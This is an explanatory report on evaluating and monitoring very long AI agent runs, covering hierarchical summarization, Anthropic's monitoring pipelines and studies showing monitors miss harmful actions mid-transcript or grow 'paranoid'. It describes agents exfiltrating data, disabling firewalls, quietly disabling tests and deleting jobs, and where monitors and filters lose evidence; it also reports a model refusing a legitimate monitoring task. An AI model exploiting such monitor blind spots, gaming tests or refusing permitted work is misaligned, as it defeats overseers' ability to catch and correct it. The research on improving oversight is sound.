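# Evaluating AI agent runs and research outputs too long for one model to read

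## Why long agent runs are hard to judge

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. At each step it runs a command, edits a file or searches the web, then uses the result to choose what to do next. Evaluating a run means deciding whether the work succeeded, how good it is, and whether the agent did anything harmful or forbidden. Developers often use another language model for this, because agents produce far more text than people have time to read. But agents can now work for days, and the record of a single run can be longer than any model can read at once. Evaluators can instead split the record into parts, have a model judge each part, and combine the judgments. Researchers worked on this method when models could read only a few pages at a time, and it lost much of its appeal once models could read whole books. It is unclear whether long agent runs will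 make it common again, because larger models, better search and direct tests of the finished work are all alternatives.

### A two-day coding job

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing program to a new database. The agent works nonstop for two days. It opens files, rewrites some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, thousands of times.

Engineers measure the size of such a job in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word; AI Toolbox, a guide to AI products, equates a million tokens with roughly 750,000 words. The full record of the run, called its trajectory or transcript, contains the agent's messages, its reasoning if the developer keeps it, and every tool call with its result. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000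 tokens with about 500 pages. If the billing job leaves a trajectory of three million tokens, the company has about 7,500 pages to review, many of them test logs and repeated printouts of the same files.

The agent cannot read all of this at once either. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at one time. It has to hold the instructions, the history so far and the model's current output, in which Anthropic includes extended thinking. With a window of a million tokens and an even pace of work, the billing agent would run out of room after about sixteen hours. In compaction, the software that runs the agent replaces the earlier part of the context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improving its work with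 its own notes. Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens, so in a task of that length it has to rely on summaries and notes for whatever no longer fits.

Compaction also makes the work harder to evaluate. By Wednesday, the agent's context contains only a summary of Monday's work, which a model wrote to help the agent continue rather than to support an audit. If the agent switched off a failing test on Monday and the summary left this out, an evaluator who receives only the final context can't find out. The full trajectory would show it, but only if someone saved it and the evaluator has a way to read it.

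Two kinds of model read this work, judges and monitors. A judge decides whether the work succeeded or how good it is, for example by checking that the billing program runs on the new database and still produces correct invoices. A monitor reads the trajectory to flag harmful or forbidden actions, such as copying customer records to an outside server. Both are useful because an agent can produce a working program and still copy the records. Researchers usually describe a monitor by its recall, the share of real problems it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of sound work it wrongly flags. They need both numbers because a monitor could get perfect recall by flagging every run.

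### Summarizing novels in pieces

Decomposed evaluation splits work into parts, judges each part and combines the judgments. It is called hierarchical evaluation when there are several layers and the higher ones read only the output of the lower ones. In an early large demonstration, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's alignment team trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. The models' context window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words.

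Besides the short window, the other difficulty was human supervision. The team was mainly interested in tasks that people find hard to supervise, and a person must read a whole novel before grading a summary of it. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting training data this way would cost more than 50 times as much per example as their own method.

A fixed algorithm first cut the book into chunks. The model summarized each chunk, shrinking the text by a factor of roughly five to ten. A program then joined the summaries of neighboring chunks, typically ten to thirteen of them, and the same model summarized the result. This repeated until one summary of the whole book remained. Three rounds of combining were enough for books of several hundred thousand words. To give the model some context from earlier in the story, the program also placed as many previous summaries from the same level as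 would fit in the context window before each new passage.

People could supervise any step of this tree. For some steps they wrote an example summary, and for others they picked the better of two machine-written summaries. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used it to train the summarizer by reinforcement learning. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given to summarize. At the bottom of the tree that text was a passage of the book, and higher up it was a string of shorter summaries. This kept the work manageable because nobody had to read the whole novel. A person could also trace an odd fact in the final summary down through the tree to the passage it came from.

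To judge the final summaries, the team did need people who had read the books. It took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and had two people read each one, write a summary, and rate the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, the machine summaries were still well below the human ones, and many read like a list of events. They also scored lower than the summaries from any single step of the tree, because errors at each level passed into the next. An agent run can likewise be poor as a whole even when every step passes its own check.

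Some of the errors came from splitting the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for a hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues pointed out that splitting can also lose facts that become important only much later, as in a mystery novel, and themes built from many small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

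Suppose a billing agent deletes a table in the fortieth hour of its run. To a monitor that sees only that hour, the deletion looks like routine cleanup, but it is a serious breach if the customer wrote in the second hour that the table must stay. Summaries can also miss gradual changes. If an agent loosens one test every few hours, no single change may seem important enough to include.

Wu and colleagues noted that a single model could map a whole book to a summary, but that it would need a very large context window. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5, which could take in up to a million tokens, enough for seven average novels from the 2021 training set. Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, called its window the longest of any large foundation model to date. Summarizing in pieces now looked like a workaround for a limit that was gone, and one that lost context,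 since a model that sees the whole chapter can tell that the hand is for a dance. But a person who wants to check the summary still has to read the whole novel, which was the other half of the original difficulty.

### The present scale

The best-known measure of how much work agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

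*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extended the measurement to tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal summarized the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), writing that recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold a year.

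The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In the new task set, the human times are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the results to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

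A broader objection is that tasks with checkable answers make models look more capable than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, agents fail at long, messy jobs far more often than METR's chart suggests. Evaluators would still have just as much work, because a run that fails after two days leaves as long a record as one that succeeds, and someone has to establish that it failed.

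Context windows have not grown nearly as fast. The leading ones are about as large as the one Google announced in early 2024. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, input and output together, according to AI Toolbox. EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026) reports one million tokens for Anthropic's model. Developers get these sizes, but consumer apps can offer less. People who use the Gemini app without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens.

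The two trends do not show that records are outgrowing windows tenfold a year, because task length is measured in human time, not tokens. A task that takes an expert a working week may take an agent a few hours and a modest amount of text, if most of the expert's time went into understanding unfamiliar code. An agent stuck on a bug that a person could fix in ten minutes can fill half a million tokens with failed attempts. Costs give an idea of how much the amount of text can vary even on the same tasks. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an agent's code changes are good enough to merge into real software projects. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on this test at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at "Max". The price per token was the same at both settings, so the cost rose more than sixfold because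 the model processed more text.

An agent's running time is no better a guide. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but these are machine hours, which have no fixed relation to METR's human hours. Agents can also work in parallel. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes a model that runs for several days and delegates to sub-agents, each of which produces its own trajectory.

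### Three different complaints about length

Calling a run "too long to judge" can mean that the record does not fit in the judge's context window, that it fits but the judge misreads it, or that the judge reads it well but doing so costs too much. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Counting a record's tokens shows whether it fits. The billing job's three million tokens exceed every window listed above, and so does the record of a 13-million-token research project. But many runs do fit. If an agent finishes without compaction, its run stayed within its own window, so a judge with a somewhat larger window can receive everything the agent saw. A larger window would fully resolve the complaint that records don't fit, but not the other two complaints.

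Misreading is harder to measure, because a judge's performance depends on what it has to find. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises over 99% accuracy for Gemini at retrieving a particular piece of information on request from a million-token window. A monitor is seldom told what to look for. It has to notice on its own that a deletion in the fortieth hour conflicts with an instruction from the second, or that a test that ran throughout Monday stopped running on Tuesday. Researchers have found that monitors become less accurate as coding sessions get longer, even when the whole session fits in the context window, and this is compatible with a high retrieval score.

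Cost is a strong argument against having the best model read every run of a busy service in full, but it is a weak argument against reading a single important run carefully. At the prices in Franzen, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so reading an 800,000-token trajectory once costs $6.40 for input alone. That is nearly as much as it costs to run the same model on an average FrontierCode task at High effort. A company that reads a thousand such trajectories a day would pay $6,400 a day. Asking ten questions about one trajectory, with a fresh reading for each, would cost $64. Caching reduces this sharply because the provider keeps the processed text for a few minutes, charging $10 per million tokens to store it and $0.20 per million to read it again. Ten questions in quick succession then cost $8 for the first and 16 cents for each of the other nine, or $9.44 in total.

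### Four ways to respond

The record can be split into parts, as in the book summaries. For the billing job, one model might read each hour of the trajectory and write a short report, and another would read the 48 reports. Each reading is short enough to fit in the model's context, and the model is less likely to misread it. In a variant called checkpoint review, the reviewer checks the work at set points during the run and the agent waits for the result before continuing, so a mistake can be caught before it affects later work. Splitting saves little money unless a cheaper model can read the parts, because some model still has to read every token. It also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound hours, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a sound 48-hour run is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. The model that reads the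 reports has to identify the false flags using only what the reports contain.

A direct judge receives the whole record in a single request. It can connect events in the second hour with events in the fortieth, which a judge reading one hour at a time cannot, and it loses no details to summarization. This approach depends on whether the record fits in the model's context window and how well the model reads at that length.

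A third option is to use an agentic judge, which has tools for searching the record and opening the parts it selects. The length of the trajectory then hardly limits it, and the cost depends on how much it opens. However, it can miss problems it doesn't look for. For instance, searching for "delete" will turn up the deleted table, but the judge will find the test that quietly stopped running only if it checks for tests that stopped.

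The evaluator can also check only the result, without reading the record. For the billing program, the company could run last year's orders through the old version and the new one and compare the invoices. This test takes the same effort whether the agent worked for two hours or two days. But it would not show that the agent copied customer records while working, and many kinds of work have no such test. METR had none when it asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use. Faisal reports that human staff had to score the designs and judged none of them good enough to use.

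## Summaries of summaries: Anthropic's monitoring of computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer for users. The company expected familiar kinds of abuse, such as spam and fraud, and thought others might appear only once people were using the product. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic's safeguards team watched for both. The method follows the book experiment, but the final summary reports on one user's activity and helps a person decide whether to warn or ban that user.

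### Harm that shows only in aggregate

A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing the page or running a click farm, which fakes clicks in bulk on advertisements that pay the website for each click. Sumers and colleagues chose this example because a single request looks the same in both cases, and the difference appears only over many requests.

AI companies usually monitor their services with classifiers, models trained to recognize particular kinds of harm. A classifier scores each interaction, and the company then looks for users with a high rate of violations. Classifiers are cheap to run, but an account that makes 300 fraudulent clicks a day could have a violation rate of zero, because no single click breaks a rule. Classifiers also tend to miss harms that their developers didn't train them to find. People could search for those harms in the unflagged traffic,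 but there is far too much of it, and reading it would intrude on users who have done nothing wrong.

An influence operation that Anthropic shut down shows the same pattern on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, based on the political aims of the operator's clients. Liking one moderate political post is unremarkable, but together the fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts.

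Anthropic's investigators used hierarchical summarization, classifiers and a system called Clio on this and other cases. *Clio* (2024) describes how the company finds coordinated misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. Clio summarizes and groups interactions from many users, while hierarchical summarization examines one user's activity in depth. Anthropic credited the tools jointly, so the case is only weak evidence for any one of them.

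### From a single interaction to a report

The first layer reads one interaction at a time, meaning a prompt and Claude's response to it. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summarizing model reduces it to a few hundred tokens of text in a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. Sumers and colleagues did not publish the summarizer's exact instructions because an attacker could use them to write text that misleads it.

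In the second layer, a model reads only these summaries, usually all from the same user. Hundreds fit in one context window. The model then writes a report that breaks the activity down by type, analyses its potential harm and cites representative interactions.

Suppose an account has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total. If each summary is 300 tokens long, the second layer reads 90,000 tokens. In 2025 the team said it worked this way because limited context meant a model could review only one interaction at a time. A window of a million tokens would hold about ten of these interactions, so even with longer windows, a question about a whole account still needs a second layer.

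The team also had to decide which reports people should read. It gave the summarizer a list of harm tiers with specific examples of each, and the summarizer assigned a tier to either a single interaction or the user's overall activity. The team also told the summarizer to flag overtly harmful behavior not on the list. The system then flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which the list had not explicitly covered.

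A human reviewer first reads the report on the user. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a violation, they open the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's prompts. They use the cited interactions to check the model's inference against the original record. The random sample helps show whether those interactions are representative, since a report could accurately cite the only three suspicious clicks in a month of ordinary testing. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries in the same way as access to the original conversations.

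### Evidence that the summaries work

Members of the safeguards team compared first-layer summaries with the original interactions, using both real traffic and colleagues' deliberate attempts to misuse the product. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (no invented content) and completeness (nothing important omitted). "Mostly" counted as sufficient, so a summary with minor faults could still pass. Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough.

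These are good results for detecting a click farm. If 4% of the summaries for a 300-interaction account are misleading, the other 288 still show the pattern. The results are less reassuring for harm that happens once. If a user steals a customer database in a single interaction, one bad summary can hide it. A long agent run can contain either kind of problem. The agent might loosen hundreds of tests, which leaves plenty of evidence, or delete one table, which may leave only a single line.

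The team found the second layer harder to evaluate because its reports contain more abstract inferences, but reviewers considered the reports highly reliable indicators of how people were using the product. The team also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' judgments, measuring recall and precision (the share of flagged users whom the reviewers confirmed as violators). It used the results to improve the instructions but gave no figures. The review procedure sends people to the original interactions only when a report already looks suspicious, so it is better at exposing false alarms than at finding users whom the reports wrongly cleared.

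Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behavior the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues took this as a sign that existing protections were largely effective, and Claude did regularly refuse to break the rules. But a monitor that misses serious cases could produce the same result. The team described the method as early research with room to improve, and said it was developing automatic measures of summary quality.

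### Where Anthropic has used the method since

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) reported that the company was using hierarchical summarization to monitor computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity. Sumers and colleagues had also planned to extend it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had given less priority to offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse because the results had not been actionable enough. Offline monitoring means any review after the fact, so this decision was not about summaries in particular, but it suggests that finding suspicious activity is of limited use if nobody can act on it.

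The same risk report described a new use, monitoring the coding agents that Anthropic's employees run. A model checked a sample of the agents' actions and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positive. A recursive summarization tool then condensed the remaining transcripts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Few organizations could have people read thousands of flagged coding sessions every week, so a system like this depends on filtering and summarization to identify the transcripts most worth reading in full.

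By April 2026, when Anthropic published a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the second stage was removing 95% of the flags. Hierarchical summarization then sent a researcher around 30 transcript summaries a week. To test this stage, the company added to a day's traffic five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people had acted out attacks. Four of the five reached the end. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also wrote that it regularly changes the filters in this stage without measuring the effect on recall.

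GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* observed that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts get through the whole pipeline to a person. It recommended that companies publish the second figure. A monitor with 95% recall is of little use if a later filter discards most of the transcripts it flags.

### What a summary can lose

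The simplest failure is that a detail disappears. As an illustration, suppose the first layer notes 95% of the relevant facts and each of three further layers keeps 90% of what it receives. The share that reaches the top is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69,

or 69%. With only one further layer, as in Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, the same rates would give about 86%. To get 90% of the facts through four layers, each layer would have to keep about 97.4%. The team's 98% completeness score can't stand in for these rates, because it is the share of summaries that were good enough and not the share of facts that survived.

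Some judgments depend on two facts. In the billing example, an evaluator needs both the customer's instruction to keep a table and the agent's deletion of it 38 hours later. If each fact has a 69% chance of reaching the top-level summary, and the losses are independent, both reach it only 48% of the time. Evidence of click fraud survives summarization much better. If an account makes 200 fraudulent clicks and the summaries omit 31% of them, about 138 remain.

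A later layer can also drop a detail that the first layer kept, because it gives the detail too little weight. Anthropic reported two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first-stage monitor flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic said this was likely because the second stage emphasized actions that might lead to much more serious harm. The company still wanted to see such cases, because the deletions clearly went against what the users intended. The second stage contains a filter and a summarizer, and either could have dropped the incidents.

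The third kind of failure is an early error that later layers repeat. Suppose the operator of a click farm begins every request with "We are testing our new page." The first layer has to state the user's intent, and it writes "interface testing" 300 times. The second layer reads 300 summaries that agree, but it can't see the original pages, where it might have noticed 300 different companies. Because the errors share a cause, reading more summaries makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

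OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide for developers whose agents summarize their own earlier work, warns of all these problems. Subtle constraints can vanish, details can get the wrong weight, and a false statement in a summary can affect everything the agent does afterwards. An agent working from a mistaken summary may run into an error message that corrects it, but a monitor's upper layer is not corrected unless someone checks the original record.

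Sampling can cause larger losses than any of these, because it happens before the first summary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, noted that Anthropic's monitors read only 0.2% of one class of internal traffic. Better summaries would not have helped with the other 99.8%. According to the blogger, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in that class.

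### Ways to lose less

A summarizer does better when its instructions specify what the summary is for. OpenAI compares the task to one support agent handing a case to the next and advises developers to tailor the instructions to the specific use. Its sample instructions ask for the steps already tried and their results, in order, and tell the model to mark uncertain facts as unverified instead of guessing. For the billing job, an evaluator could require each first-layer summary to list every deletion, every change to a test and every instruction from the customer. The instruction from the second hour would then stay in the record even though it seemed minor at the time.

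A summary written for one question may be useless for another. If the first layer of summaries did not cover copying, a model has to read the whole record again to answer a later question about whether the agent copied customer records. The two deletion incidents at Anthropic show a similar risk, since a stage focused on the gravest dangers passed over ordinary damage. Sumers and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the summaries cover any overtly harmful behavior as well as the listed harms.

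Evaluators can also keep the most important evidence word for word. OpenAI instructs its summarizer to quote error messages and codes exactly. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) goes further in summarizing the runs of agents working on cybersecurity exercises. Its summarizer reads ten steps at a time, along with its summary of the previous ten. It copies the agent's actions exactly, because a small change in a command can change what the command does. When an output is too structured to summarize, such as a long error trace, the model writes a placeholder and an ordinary program inserts the original text, up to three times per run. The program cannot misquote the output, but the model still selects which outputs to keep. An early mistake can also spread, because each summary feeds into the next.

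Links to the source, which the book summaries also had, let a reader check a claim without trusting the layers in between. Anthropic's reviewers can open the interactions that a report cites. This works well for catching errors in what a summary says but does little for omissions, because an omitted fact has no link. Random samples help catch omissions if the problem is common. A random sample of 20 interactions from a 300-interaction account would almost certainly include some fraud if half the activity were fraudulent, but it would have only a 1 in 15 chance of including a single problematic interaction.

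Links also work only if the provider keeps the records they point to, and some business customers pay for services on the condition that it keeps none. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic was moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it had caught several attacks made through stolen accounts only by looking across many requests. For customers who object, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported in November that the system had entered public beta.

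## Reading a whole coding session at once

A direct judge reads the original record, so it doesn't lose information to summarization. If it read a full context window as reliably as a single page, evaluators would have to split only the records that don't fit in the window.

Models generally do not read long inputs evenly. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and varied only the length of the input. Performance still fell as the input grew, often unevenly, and researchers now call this problem context rot. Hong and colleagues thought that performance might suffer more in real applications, which are far more complex.

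### Missed actions in long transcripts

In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether monitors of coding agents have this weakness. These monitors often have to classify transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but earlier test sets rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. Each model read a whole transcript and had to begin its answer with "true" if it found a harmful action and "false" if it did not.

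The researchers built the long transcripts in two ways. For the easier test, they took a clean session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a harmful step to one of the agent's commands, which either sent some of the user's data to an outside server or downloaded and ran a script. For the harder test, they joined clean Claude Code sessions to transcripts from the MonitorBench benchmark in which an agent disables a firewall. The harmful passage stayed the same, so the researchers could see how the surrounding material affected detection.

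The researchers adjusted each model's instructions until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, so that no monitor could score well by flagging nearly everything. They did not measure the exact rate below that limit, so one model may have been more cautious than another. Comparisons between models are therefore unreliable, and comparing a model with itself at different transcript lengths is safer.

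The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work preceded the MonitorBench transcripts. A miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at about 3% or less, so excellent results on short transcripts did not guarantee similar results on long ones. In the easier test, all three models also did much worse on long transcripts, and none caught every harmful command.

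Monitors were also worst at detecting harmful commands in the middle of a transcript. In the firewall test, detection fell to 5% when the harmful transcript had 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it and the monitor did not use extended thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Since a monitor in this study could flag up to 2% of clean transcripts, a 5% detection rate is not much better than flagging at random. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also fell, but much less.

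More reasoning usually improved recall, but a larger reasoning allowance did not always help. Opus 4.6 did not use the extra allowance, and GPT-5.4 did no better with it when the padding came before the firewall transcripts.

### Reminders, repeated checks and training

The monitors could recognize the added commands when the transcript stopped right after them. This suggested that they missed the commands in long transcripts because they had stopped following their instructions, so the researchers inserted a reminder after every tool call to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped with the obvious commands, but not with the subtler firewall cases when these had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

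Repeated checks were another partial remedy. The monitor read the transcript up to a certain action, gave a verdict, and later reread it from the start to a later action. Each harmful action was then near the end of at least one reading, where the monitor was more likely to notice it. More frequent checks could improve detection, but they also multiplied the text the monitor had to read.

Training gave weaker results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of examples of up to 65,000 tokens. The first set contained real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks added. Training on it greatly improved performance on the easier test, which closely resembled it, but made no statistically significant difference on the firewall transcripts. The second set contained invented company spending logs, with rules about which employees needed approval for which purchases.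 Training on it helped slightly on the easier test but made the model worse on the firewall transcripts, and using more varied logs did not help. The researchers considered neither set good enough for training a monitor, but still thought better training could reduce the problem.

All the harmful actions in this study fit into a short stretch of the transcript. That favors splitting the transcript, because a judge reading only the right part would see the whole violation. The researchers did not test problems that build up over a session. A direct judge should have the advantage on those, but the researchers thought they could be even harder for monitors to detect.

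### Harmless runs that look suspicious

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite error in much shorter transcripts in *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They used a simulated bank in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes each friend and pays them. They lengthened these runs to more than 50,000 tokens by inserting extra email and file searches, then made pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent broke a rule.

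The monitor read each run in full and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The team's main measure was the suspicion gap, the mean score of the malicious runs minus the mean score of the benign ones. A large positive gap means the monitor can tell the two kinds of run apart. If the gap is zero, the scores don't help distinguish them, however high or low they are.

According to the paper's abstract, standard monitors rated benign runs as more suspicious than malicious ones once the context exceeded 30,000 tokens. The detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show a milder failure. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, the gap between the suspicion scores of malicious and benign runs shrank to nearly zero. Yang and colleagues call the problem paranoia, which implies high scores for benign runs, but low scores for malicious runs could also shrink the gap.

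The inserted searches may have caused some of the suspicion. In three of the four kinds of test, they made up more than half of the text in the longest runs, giving those runs an unusual mix of activity. But in the test where an agent splits up a forbidden payment, inserted material was only about 6% of the text, and the gap still shrank sharply.

The two studies may have found the same weakness in different forms. Suppose a monitor can no longer distinguish good runs from bad ones and flags 30% of both. If researchers adjust its instructions until it flags only 2% of clean runs, it will also flag only about 2% of harmful ones, and the weakness will appear as missed harmful actions. The Fellows limited false alarms in this way, but Yang and colleagues did not, so a monitor in their tests could flag everything.

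### A ledger between the record and the judge

Yang and colleagues proposed using one model to find the facts and another to judge them. The first model reads the transcript and fills in a short form, called the ledger, which has different fields for each kind of violation. The second model scores the run from the ledger alone.

| Violation | Example | What the ledger records |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled recipient | One letter of the payee's address is wrong | The task, the exact address in the tool call, and pass or fail |
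| Wrong person for a role | The user wants to pay the Logistics Lead, Jake, but the agent pays Olivia | The role, the person who holds it, the actual recipient, and pass or fail |
| Split payment | Three payments of $3,100 take the place of a forbidden $9,500 transfer | The type of expense, the number of payments, and a list of recipients and amounts |
| Ignored restriction | The user allows only resort payments, but the agent spends dining funds | The restriction, what the agent did, and pass or fail |

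In the Logistics Lead example, the first model receives the full transcript and instructions that describe it as a data validator. It has to identify the role in the user's request, find the file that lists who holds that role, and copy the recipient from the payment command. It writes a short ledger with the entries "Logistics Lead", "Jake" and "Olivia", and marks the run as a fail because the names differ. The second model receives only this ledger and a scoring guide, not the emails or the file searches. The guide assigns 1 to a clear pass and 4 to a clear violation, and reserves 5 for strong evidence of deception or a ledger in which the first model refused the task. The second model then gives a score and a one-sentence reason.

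The neutral instructions also prevented refusals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as a standard monitor on the split payments, it refused on every run of up to 40,000 tokens and on at least 80% of the longer ones. The team thought the model had mistaken the task for a request to help with money laundering. The model did not refuse when the instructions asked it to extract entries from a log, but the resulting list of payments sometimes looked so ordinary that the second model did not recognize the violation.

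With the ledger, the suspicion gap for Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1.5 in most of the tests, even in the longest runs. The scoring guide gives an idea of how good this is. If every fail scores 4 and every pass scores 1, the gap equals

3 × (recall − false positive rate).

A gap of 1.5 would then correspond to a difference of 50 percentage points, for example a monitor that catches 60% of violations and wrongly fails 10% of sound runs. Such a monitor would be far better than chance, but too unreliable for a bank. The ledger helped all seven Claude models in the study catch ignored restrictions, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex tasks.

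It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from separating facts from judgment. The standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious, while the ledger's instructions specified which kind of violation to check for. In three of the four tests, the first model also wrote a pass or fail verdict, so it had already done much of the judging. The standard monitor was also poor at catching two kinds of violation, wrong recipients and ignored restrictions, at every length, so the ledger's gains on those did not come from undoing the effects of length.

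The first model still reads the whole transcript, so the ledger doesn't help when a record is too long for that model's context window. The ledger's success suggests that a model can often find evidence in a long record if it knows what to look for. But a ledger, like a summary written for one question, leaves out anything nobody asked about.

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) added hints to the transcript about where a command came from, whether it affected security, and whether the task ruled out its effects. These hints significantly improved weak monitors that first extract evidence and then evaluate it, with little extra computation.

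### Length or clutter

Researchers disagree about whether length itself causes these errors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. If this is right, every unnecessary token lowers performance somewhat.

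*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes the loss to competing content instead. Its experiments had models look up a value in texts of 512 to 32,000 tokens, where the rest of the text was either neutral filler or statements in the same format as the evidence. At equal length, the loss depended on what the rest of the text contained. Most of it came from statements that gave a different value for the same item, and a single such statement multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

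A coding session contains many similar passages that a judge could confuse. The billing agent, for example, may print the same settings file twenty times, with a different database address in each version. Deleting old test logs should help the judge if the problem is the session's length. If the problem is confusion between similar passages, deleting the logs would do little, and the evaluator would have to remove outdated versions of the file. But those versions may be evidence, because the agent's mistake could lie in the change from one to the next.

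The Fellows' results fit either explanation, because their padding was real coding work, which lengthened the transcripts and also added many ordinary commands that resembled the harmful one. The lookup experiments separated these effects, but they stopped at 32,000 tokens and tested retrieving facts, which is easier than noticing an unspecified problem.

Session length also affects some models more than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had a pair of records and a rule to apply, their average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but only two models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, caused the decline. They lost up to 39 percentage points and ended barely above chance, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions did not predict which models would fail.

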